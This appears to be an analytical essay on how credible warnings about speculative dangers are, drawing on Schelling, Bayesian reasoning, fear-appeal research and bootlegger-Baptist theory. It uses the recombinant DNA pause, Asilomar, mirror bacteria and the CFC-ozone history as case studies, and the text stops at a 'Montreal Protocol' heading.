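A precise warning can remain credible through a long period in which nothing happens. Schelling points out that someone who lives through one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. But a speaker who states a probability risks losing some credibility with each quiet year, a risk that a speaker who never gives a rate avoids. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a claimed danger is real. If the claim was a one-in-six chance of disaster every year, ten years without a disaster should reduce the listener's confidence to about 14%. If the claim was a 1% chance every year, it should fall only to about 47%.

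Vague threats are less credible. Schelling's rule is that a person making a threat must say he *will* act, because saying he *may* act admits that he still has a choice. If the other side ignores him and he does nothing, he confirms their suspicion that he never wanted to act. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders lose popularity at home when they escalate a crisis and then back down, which gives foreign governments a reason to believe their threats. A leader who only hints gives up much of this advantage, because nobody can be sure that he has broken his word. Scholars disagree about how often leaders actually lose popularity this way. Schelling allows an exception for the country in the limited war, whose "may" is believable because the final step really is outside its control.

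A scientist who says that a technology "may" cause a catastrophe isn't admitting to a lack of resolve, since the scientist doesn't decide whether it happens. But anyone can say the same thing without giving anything up, whether or not the danger is real. Economists call this cheap talk, and most bargaining models assume that it has little or no influence.

Experimental evidence suggests that empty threats can have some effect. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) describes a game, played for real rewards, in which a defender tried to keep rivals from entering. Threats that did not reduce the defender's rewards still deterred rivals in the early rounds, and defenders who had made threats became more eager to fight. The game involved threats between players, so it is only suggestive about warnings of natural or technical dangers. But it gives some reason to expect that empty threats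 and warnings will work for a while, and that people who have made them will find it harder to back down.

### How much a warning should change an estimate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and a speaker warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. That makes 45 true warnings and 570 false ones. Because only 45 of the 615 warnings are true, a warning about a technology should raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 5% to about 7%.

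A more careful speaker also warns about 90% of the dangerous technologies but only 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 45 true warnings and about 48 false ones, so a warning from this speaker should raise the estimated chance of danger to about 49%. Even if both speakers use the same words, listeners should respond differently because the careful speaker is less likely to warn when there is no danger.

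Bayes' rule gives the new estimate as ph / (ph + (1 − p)f), where p is the estimate before the warning, h is the chance that the speaker would warn if the danger were real, and f is the chance that the speaker would warn if it were not. For a given p, the new estimate depends only on the ratio of h to f, which is 1.5 for the first speaker and 18 for the second.

A large change in the estimate doesn't always change the decision. By expected value, the government that had to permit, stage or ban a technology should stage it at any harm probability between about 2.1% and 57%, which includes 5%, 7% and 49%. But even a weak warning can change the decision when the estimate starts near a threshold. If the government had started at 1.5%, the first speaker's warning would have raised its estimate to about 2.2%, enough to move it from permitting the technology to staging it.

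An interest in the outcome usually weakens a warning by raising f, because someone who gains from a restriction has a reason to ask for it even when there is no danger. But that interest doesn't show that the warning is false. If the speaker would give the warning whatever the facts were, the estimate stays at 5%. It would fall below 5% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was present, which would be unusual. The same is true of reassurance, so a manufacturer who would call its product safe in almost any circumstances tells people very little by doing so.

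An interested party's silence can be more informative than its warning. If the first speaker looks at a technology and says nothing, the estimate should fall from 5% to about 1.3%, because this speaker gives a warning at almost every opportunity.

A warning that harms the speaker's own interests usually deserves more weight, because people are less willing to accept that harm for a false alarm. Scientists who ask for a ban on their own line of research are an example. However, the risk of harm has to discourage false warnings more than true ones. If fear of ridicule halves both of the first speaker's rates, to 45% for true warnings and 30% for false ones, the ratio is still 1.5 and the warning is no stronger as evidence than before. A personal sacrifice is also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. A sincere expert who is easily alarmed may have as high a false-warning rate as a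 lobbyist.

Evidence that others can check avoids much of this difficulty. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, because an honest person can call a reputable doctor or open audited accounts. He adds that penalties for tax fraud make a tax return more convincing. Someone warning about a technology can do much the same by publishing the proposed mechanism and saying which experimental result would count against it.

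The number of people who give a warning matters only to the extent that they judged it separately. Ten speakers like the first one who reach their conclusions independently should together raise the estimate from 5% to about 75%. Ten people who sign a letter because they trust the person who wrote it add almost no evidence beyond that person's own warning, so the estimate should stay near 7%. Most long lists of signatures fall between these extremes, and a reader can't tell where from the list alone.

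### Why frightening messages persuade

Real audiences don't calculate like this, and a speaker may persuade them more effectively by frightening them. Most of the evidence on frightening audiences comes from health campaigns. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes a fear appeal as a message that people will suffer serious harm unless they adopt the recommended behaviour.

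In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies in a comprehensive meta-analysis. It has become a standard reference for the claim that fear appeals work, though later researchers summarise it with different degrees of caution. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* says it concluded that fear appeals work. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that they are particularly effective at changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour "under specific circumstances".

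Fear appeals appear to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than a lasting change of habit. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that fear can change behaviour as long as people believe they can protect themselves. People who feel helpless may instead deny the risk or stop paying attention.

Other researchers doubt that fear appeals work reliably. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. When Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, the parents' answers showed more belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes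 and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour may matter less in politics. A vaccination campaign fails if people approve of the vaccine but don't get it, whereas a campaign for a ban may need only their approval or vote. Both of the favourable circumstances may also be present, since supporting a ban is a single act and the ban offers an obvious means of protection.

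Vaccination campaigns may be a poor guide to how warnings about speculative risks work. They describe diseases that doctors have seen and ask people to do something about their own health, whereas a warning about a speculative risk describes something nobody has seen, and the burden of the restriction often falls on other people. The closest evidence concerns COVID-19. *Accepting Restrictions* cites a finding that people who scored high on emotionality, a personality trait linked to fearfulness, were more willing to accept limits meant to slow the virus. This correlation with personality doesn't show that a frightening message would make anyone more willing.

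A message can persuade people without being true. Honest and dishonest speakers both have a reason to use fear if it works, so an alarming tone is poor evidence of whether the danger is real.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The people who frighten the public may not be the people who profit from the restriction. The economist Bruce Yandle came to this idea after joining the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses opposed to expensive rules. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and that some businesses feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

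Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation takes its name from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they gain customers when their legal competitors close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and regulators are content because it is easy to administer. With a speculative risk, sincere campaigners can play the role of the Baptists and established firms that of the bootleggers, if the firms can afford safety requirements that would ruin a smaller rival. Regulatory capture can begin this way, with a rule that serves the firms it covers.

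Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out, which is a serious omission for restrictions that depend on public fear. The theory is also easy to overuse, because almost every rule benefits somebody and a determined critic can always find a bootlegger. Opponents of restrictions have profitable allies too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with experience in government, finds the pattern everywhere but says the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations.

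The bootlegger's profits are a reason to examine how the rule is designed, but they aren't evidence about whether drinking is harmful. Yandle complains that regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a single target for each plant would have reduced pollution just as much at far lower cost. He thinks regulators like uniform rules partly because they are easier to enforce. When a rule costs more than its stated purpose requires, it makes sense to ask who benefits from the extra cost. Officials can then change the rule's design without denying the danger.

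### Calling a fear a panic

Critics of restrictions often say that the public is panicking. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Past examples include alarm over dime novels, comic books, films and video games. He argues that such panics depend on threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. He borrows the idea from foreign policy, where Chaim Kaufmann used it to study the case for the Iraq War.

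Thierer takes the structure of a fear appeal from Douglas Walton, who studies argumentation. The speaker describes a frightening situation, says that a certain action will cause it, and concludes that the listener should not take that action. Walton treats threats separately because they have an extra premise, in which the speaker commits himself to making the bad consequence happen. Schelling similarly holds that a threat needs a commitment.

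Thierer then shows how to challenge such an argument, using the claim that violent games make children violent. The evidence for the link may be poor, and a child's family or mental state may explain the violence better. Children also react differently to the same game. Even if some games harm some children, parents may be able to deal with the problem without a general ban. These objections are worth considering for any proposed restriction, and the last one applies even when the danger is real.

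Whether a fear appeal is sound depends on whether its premises are true, so he goes too far when he treats fear appeals as logical fallacies or myths. "Don't touch that wire, it's live" has the structure Walton describes, and it is excellent advice if the wire is live. Calling a reaction a panic describes how people are behaving and doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

Threat inflation is a stronger charge and requires more proof. Thierer quotes a definition by the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, in which elites create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Anyone who makes the charge therefore needs such an analysis to compare with the warning, and for a speculative risk there may not be one that both sides accept. A critic can still show that a speaker exaggerated by hiding doubts or claiming more certainty than the evidence allowed, but this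 doesn't establish how large the danger is.

The history of panics over media is also a limited guide. It is a reason to start by assigning a low probability to claims that a new form of entertainment will ruin the young. But millions of children read comic books, so researchers could look for the harm and society could adjust if they found any. Thierer prefers to learn and adapt as problems appear, which assumes that people will have the chance to do both.

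### Terms that make a bargain bad

A government that can't tell whether a danger is real can still examine the terms it would be agreeing to. Five features should make it suspicious of those terms, even if it believes the warning.

**A deadline set by the proposer.** Some dangers have real deadlines, but a proposer can also create urgency by waiting until there is little time to negotiate. Schelling gives the example of a provision that Congress attaches to a bill at the end of a session. The president has no time to negotiate, and if he refuses the provision, he is responsible for losing the whole bill. Officials should ask what would happen the day after the deadline. If the emergency is real, they can agree to a short measure that covers it and negotiate the rest later.

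When the evidence for a warning is secret, listeners can judge the warning only by the speaker's reputation. If the speaker has a stake in the outcome, the warning may justify raising their estimate of the danger only slightly, such as from 5% to 7%. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example when publication would explain how to make a weapon. The government can then let independent experts examine the evidence, including some who doubt the danger. Openness also protects against extortion. Schelling notes that publicity may prevent someone from making a threat that would fail if exposed.

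A proposer can use an all-or-nothing vote to pass an unrelated provision along with a safety measure. Suppose the safety measure would benefit the public by 100 units and the unrelated provision would harm it by 90. A legislature that must accept or reject the whole package should accept it, because the public still gains 10 units. If the legislature could vote on the parts separately, it could pass only the safety measure, and the public would gain 100. A more valuable safety measure can offset more harm from unrelated provisions, so the proposer can gain more from this tactic when the danger is real. A proposer may reply that the parts work only together, but should then be able to explain why.

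A restriction adopted under deep uncertainty should include a review clause so that it can change when the uncertainty shrinks. In the earlier example, a ban that the government would lift on good evidence of safety was worth far more than a permanent one. A review clause secures that advantage only if it specifies what evidence would count and lets researchers collect it.

An expiry date forces a restriction's supporters to make their case again, whereas a review can end with officials filing a report and leaving the rule alone. This matters because, as Yandle argues, a regulation comes out of a costly political struggle, and those who gained from it will resist reform. But automatic expiry is risky when the feared harm is irreversible, since a distracted legislature could let a necessary ban lapse. For something like mirror bacteria, a government might reasonably require regular reviews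 and keep the ban in force until the legislature votes to end it.

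## Recombinant DNA: a research pause over a conjectured danger

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the added genes each time it divides. Nobody was known to have been harmed by this work when, in July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of it. Several of the eleven did such experiments themselves, so the limit would apply to them too.

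Their chairman, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, had already stopped one of his own experiments. His laboratory planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Mertz in June 1971 and telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and the bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

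Two years later the problem had spread beyond a single laboratory. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two plasmids, each carrying a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

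### The letter and the pause

The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science*. It pointed out that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a new gene in a laboratory strain might spread widely among people, animals or plants. The committee asked scientists not to make plasmids that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. It also asked them not to join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria, because such molecules might spread and make cancer more common.

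For the cancer fear to come true, a bacterium would have to escape the laboratory, perhaps by infecting a worker, and then survive in the gut or pass its new DNA to a bacterium that could. The viral genes would then have to get into human cells and make them cancerous. In 1974 nobody could estimate how likely any of these steps was, and the Berg letter describes the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

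Some reassuring evidence already existed. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, specialists had found no known case of a laboratory virus causing cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, although a firm conclusion needed a fuller search. But laboratory habits made an escape easy to imagine. Fredrickson describes researchers sucking up cultures by mouth through pipettes plugged only with cotton.

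The letter asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, which set a date for scientists to reconsider the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

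### Asilomar and the grading of containment

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted researchers to wait for safer bacteria before using DNA from animal viruses. On the last morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the organisers' full statement. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

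In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, using a scale with four grades. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

| Conjectured risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
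| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, where no new hazard is expected | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Giving a very virulent microbe resistance to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

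Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes remained off limits, as did growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for organisms that could not live outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on walls and careful workers. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who after the letter had pledged to stop some of his own experiments, later developed a strain of *E. coli* called χ1776. It needed a cell-wall chemical that is scarce in the human gut, and bile killed it. The NIH standard allowed no more than one cell in 100 million of such hosts to preserve the added DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so roughly 10,000 could still preserve it,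 which helps to explain the separate limit on large volumes.

Berg and colleagues intended the grades to be provisional. They listed open questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and whether added DNA helps or hinders them, and called for research on them. The scheme was therefore a staged constraint, though they did not say how much evidence would justify moving an experiment from one grade to another.

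### Washington and Cambridge

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines turned the scale into four laboratory levels, P1 to P4, and three grades of bacterial host. They applied only to scientists with NIH funding, but Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

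The first serious local challenge to the NIH rules came two weeks later. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. The city appointed a review board of residents, most of whom knew little about molecular biology. After months of hearing evidence, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra precautions, and the council made this law in February 1977. The board's position ended up fairly close to that of the scientists, many of whom had feared that a frightened public would forbid the work.

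Congress was considering harsher measures. Members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, and one approach would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was complete. Two major bills got through committee, but neither house voted on any of the 12. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time and so had his own decisions to defend, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists lobbied strongly against the bills and that legislators' enthusiasm cooled.

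Fredrickson nevertheless admits that the NIH made a serious mistake by not including a procedure for revising the guidelines, which clearly needed revision within six months. Officials had to hold hearings, deal with an environmental impact statement and satisfy lawyers in the department above them, so the rules stayed practically frozen for 30 months while knowledge advanced. In June 1977, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, examined whether *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could become an epidemic germ, and largely dismissed the danger. By that October, Berg had also lowered his estimate of the risk. Fredrickson thinks the molecular biologists should have brought in more experts on infection from the start.

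### Feeding a tumour virus to mice

Researchers could directly test one step in the cancer scenario, whether bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect an animal with the virus. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. Any infection would leave antibodies in the blood. If bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to any animal, they should be able to deliver polyoma to mice.

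In May 1977, opponents sued to stop the study. A federal court refused to stop it in March 1978. If the opponents had won, they would have blocked an experiment that could show whether the restrictions were necessary.

Working under maximum containment, the team put the complete polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. In related tests, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*) measured the infectivity of the viral DNA alone. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times that dose, did not become infected. Swallowing was the accident that worried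 people most about a gut bacterium.

Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with a virus that infects bacteria, into which they had inserted two copies of polyoma DNA end to end, though far less readily than with polyoma itself. The experiments also covered only one virus in one kind of animal, and did not address toxin genes or antibiotic resistance. But they tested the most frightening scenario from 1974 under conditions that favoured infection, and bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not infect the mice.

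The main relaxation had already begun on 2 January 1979, two months before Israel and colleagues published, when new guidelines took effect. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and included a procedure for further changes. The evidence from Falmouth and from meetings of virus experts seems to have mattered more at this stage than the mouse experiments. Johnson traces the later steps. In January 1980 the NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and the NIH adopted it in April 1982.

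### Was it a good bargain?

The restrictions affected researchers first. Some gave up experiments for seven months, and many then had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories or wait for weakened bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its work to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down in England. Patients would have been harmed if the rules had held back a useful drug, but human insulin from bacteria was on sale by 1982, so any delay to that product was probably a few years at most.

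Berg's laboratory may have given up the most. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a historical study published for the conference's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, re-examines Mertz's abandoned experiment. By June 1971 she had isolated a plasmid carrying a group of *E. coli* genes and shown that its DNA could be put back into the bacterium. Her group therefore had some of the tools for cloning genes well before Boyer and Cohen announced their work. Both men later profited from the technology. Stanford applied to patent their method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976.

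This case does not fit the bootlegger pattern very well. Boyer and Cohen had both signed a request to restrict their own field, and no established industry stood to gain by shutting out rivals. Companies later had an advantage because the NIH lacked the power to make its guidelines legally binding on private laboratories, but nobody needed to invent a danger in 1974 to create that advantage.

A more serious criticism is that scientists used self-regulation to keep control. Berg chose who attended Asilomar, and the 16 journalists there had to hold their stories until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, circulated a letter in which they argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about liability and outside regulators.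 According to Fredrickson, this made the participants more determined to reach an agreement and show that they could finish what they had started. This and the lobbying of 1977 are good evidence that many scientists wanted to avoid legislation.

This is weaker evidence that scientists raised the alarm as a tactic to avoid outside control. If they had only wanted to be left alone, they could have said nothing, because Congress was paying little attention to these experiments before the Berg letter. The letter drew attention to them and asked a government agency to oversee the work.

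The meeting largely left weapons and ethics off its agenda. Baltimore, who opened it, reportedly told participants to leave aside biological warfare and the alteration of human genes, and neither subject appears in the summary statement by Berg and colleagues. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, reasoning that the international convention of 1972 already covered it. The convention had not stopped the Soviet Union, which had joined it, from secretly running a large weapons programme, but NIH guidelines could not have done so either.

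Defenders of Asilomar reply that a narrower agenda made agreement possible in three and a half days. If the participants had also tried to settle the morality of changing human genes, they might have agreed on nothing, leaving laboratories without common safety rules. This is a reasonable defence of the meeting but a weaker one of what followed, because no comparable public meeting took up the omitted subjects soon afterwards. By 1990 the NIH's advisory committee was reviewing a plan to put a recombinant gene into patients. Scientists returned to Asilomar for the anniversary in February 2025 with a programme that included biological weapons.

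The anniversary did not produce a settled verdict. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg would not answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm. Fredrickson argued in 1991 that the absence of any disaster since then should not count against the decision, because nobody at Asilomar could have known there would be none. He is right about the pause. It lasted seven months and affected a small part of the field, and time to think is valuable when a harm might be irreversible. The frozen rules of 1977 and 1978 are much harder to defend, because reassuring evidence existed by then and the procedure could not use it.

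### The warning about mirror bacteria

Like Berg's committee, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 raised the alarm about research that some of them had hoped to pursue. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis, which fills a 299-page technical report, persuaded them of the danger. Their group also included specialists in immunology and ecology, so they had sought much of the outside knowledge that Fredrickson found missing in the 1970s. The later reassurance about *E. coli* is therefore only modest evidence that this alarm is false too.

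Berg's committee deferred two types of experiment that laboratories were ready to do, and scheduled a meeting to reconsider. The ban on mirror bacteria proposed in 2024 interrupts less current work, because nobody can build one yet, but it has no comparable date for a decision. The history only slightly supports Ting Zhu's comparison of this proposal to an early ban on molecular cloning. Scientists did restrict cloning early, and it survived because the restriction was narrow and eventually loosened.

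Both fears depend heavily on whether an altered bacterium could live outside the laboratory. K-12 turned out to be bad at this. A mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists who issued the warning think that its resistance to immune systems and predators could more than make up for this. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language news summary from kz24.news, reports a further doubt raised by British government science advisers, who noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells.

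The remedies of the 1970s would not carry over easily to mirror life. Rowe and Martin could build the organism people feared in a secure laboratory and feed it to mice, but the proposed ban would rule out such a test for mirror life. Weakening a mirror strain would make an accident less likely, but someone who wanted a dangerous strain could try to restore what its makers had removed. The Asilomar participants could make laboratories safer while largely setting aside deliberate misuse, but a mirror-life policy that did the same would miss much of the problem.

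Mirror bacteria remain hypothetical in October 2026. In *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that nobody should create them, but Ireland adds that preventing it is proving difficult. According to the summary on kz24.news, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned this year of possible catastrophic consequences, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks and possible rules. The Straits Times calls for global rules, limits on work aimed at mirror life, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

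Governments drafting such rules could copy the Asilomar scale by placing few limits on single mirror molecules, setting stricter limits on large sets of mirror proteins, and banning work on a complete mirror cell. They would also need a procedure for changing the grades and people with the authority to use it, both of which the 1976 guidelines lacked.

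## The ozone layer: limits on CFCs before damage was seen

In June 1974, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that the CFCs used in spray cans and refrigerators might be destroying the ozone layer. Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Without it, this light would cause more sunburn, skin cancer and crop damage.

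The chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, blamed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies had welcomed these gases because they were safe to handle. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* recounts that earlier refrigerants were flammable, corrosive or toxic, and sometimes killed people. Manufacturers found that CFCs also worked well as propellants, and by 1968 they were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year. Berg's letter had asked mainly scientists for a sacrifice, but a limit on CFCs would affect a large industry and most households in rich countries.

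### The chlorine chain

CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last a long time in the air. Rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere can't break them apart. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would drift upwards until, at about 20 to 40 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light knocked chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom could then take part in two reactions:

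Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a single oxygen atom takes the oxygen from the chlorine monoxide, leaving the chlorine free to destroy more ozone. The chain stops for a while if the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release the chlorine. The chain ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

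Molina and Rowland judged how serious this might be by comparing it with an earlier worry about exhaust from high-flying aircraft. If companies kept making CFCs at the 1972 rate, the stratosphere would eventually receive about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimetre of ground. Other researchers had estimated that a similar flow of nitric oxide from aircraft would reduce total ozone by 6%, and the key chlorine reaction was about six times faster than its nitrogen counterpart.

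Researchers had measured the two main CFCs in the lower atmosphere and found roughly as much as industry had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them quickly. Chemists had also measured how fast the main reactions ran in the laboratory. But nobody had detected the chlorine chain reaction in the stratosphere or traced any loss of ozone to CFCs. Molina and Rowland had to estimate how fast air mixes upwards, and they warned that their calculation covered only reactions between gases. Scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaved on the surface of particles.

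They also explained why waiting could lead to more damage. A CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years, and at constant production the concentration would climb to between 10 and 30 times its 1974 level. Because the gases take years to rise into the stratosphere, any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after it was first noticed, even if production fell.

The danger was a speculative risk in this report's terms, but the theory behind it could have failed several tests. In 1975 balloon flights found CFCs in the stratosphere at about the expected levels, and by 1977 the chemist James Anderson had detected chlorine monoxide there. Its absence would have been strong evidence against the theory.

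### An unproven theory and a cheap ban

DuPont, the largest producer, replied that the theory was unproven, which was true in 1975, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. But it did not say how much evidence would be enough, and CFCs would keep accumulating while researchers gathered it. The 2024 proposal on mirror bacteria likewise did not say how much evidence of safety would be enough to allow their creation.

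In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a wide margin of error, and judged that delaying action by a year or two would do little extra harm. In March 1978 US regulators issued rules that ended nearly all use of CFCs as aerosol propellants, with exceptions for essential products such as asthma inhalers. Aerosols had made up about half of American CFC use. Sweden, Canada and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community settled for a cap on production capacity and a partial cut in aerosols.

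The ban came before anyone had observed damage, but it cost very little. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbons such as butane, which were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, or sell pump sprays and roll-on sticks. Many shoppers had already given up aerosols. The ban mainly hurt the companies that made CFCs. Regulators did not ban CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, because replacements were not ready.

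In expected-value terms, a small probability of serious harm is enough to justify a measure this cheap. The aerosol ban is therefore good evidence that governments can act on a well-specified theory, but weak evidence about warnings that call for expensive measures.

### The forecasts fell, and then the hole appeared

The predictions kept changing after the ban. In 1979 the Academy more than doubled its estimate of eventual ozone loss, to about 16%. It lowered the figure to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Each estimate was based on emissions continuing at a steady rate, and the changes came largely from new laboratory measurements of the rates of particular reactions.

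Pressure for more rules eased as the estimates fell. The US Environmental Protection Agency had suggested wider limits in 1980 but did not pursue them. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, when further regulation seemed unlikely. Opponents could fairly say that a forecast that moved from 7% to 16% and then to 3% was a poor basis for a precise policy, but these changes were a weaker argument for ignoring the danger, since every estimate predicted some ozone loss.

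In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley was thinning dramatically every spring. NASA satellites showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick under ground-level conditions. Before 1979, nobody had recorded a value below 220. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists the lowest Antarctic readings as 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985.

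None of the Academy's forecasts had included an ozone hole. Scientists later worked out that clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere, and that reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into destructive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys the ozone within weeks. Molina and Rowland had set this particle chemistry aside in 1974 because nobody understood it. They correctly predicted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but not where or how the worst loss would happen.

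The 1984 forecast used better laboratory data than any before it, but it was the most misleading of the four. Daniel Farber's advice that the truth may lie outside all of the disagreeing models fits this case well. But the missing reaction could have locked chlorine away instead of releasing it, and then the last forecast would have been too high.

### The Montreal Protocol

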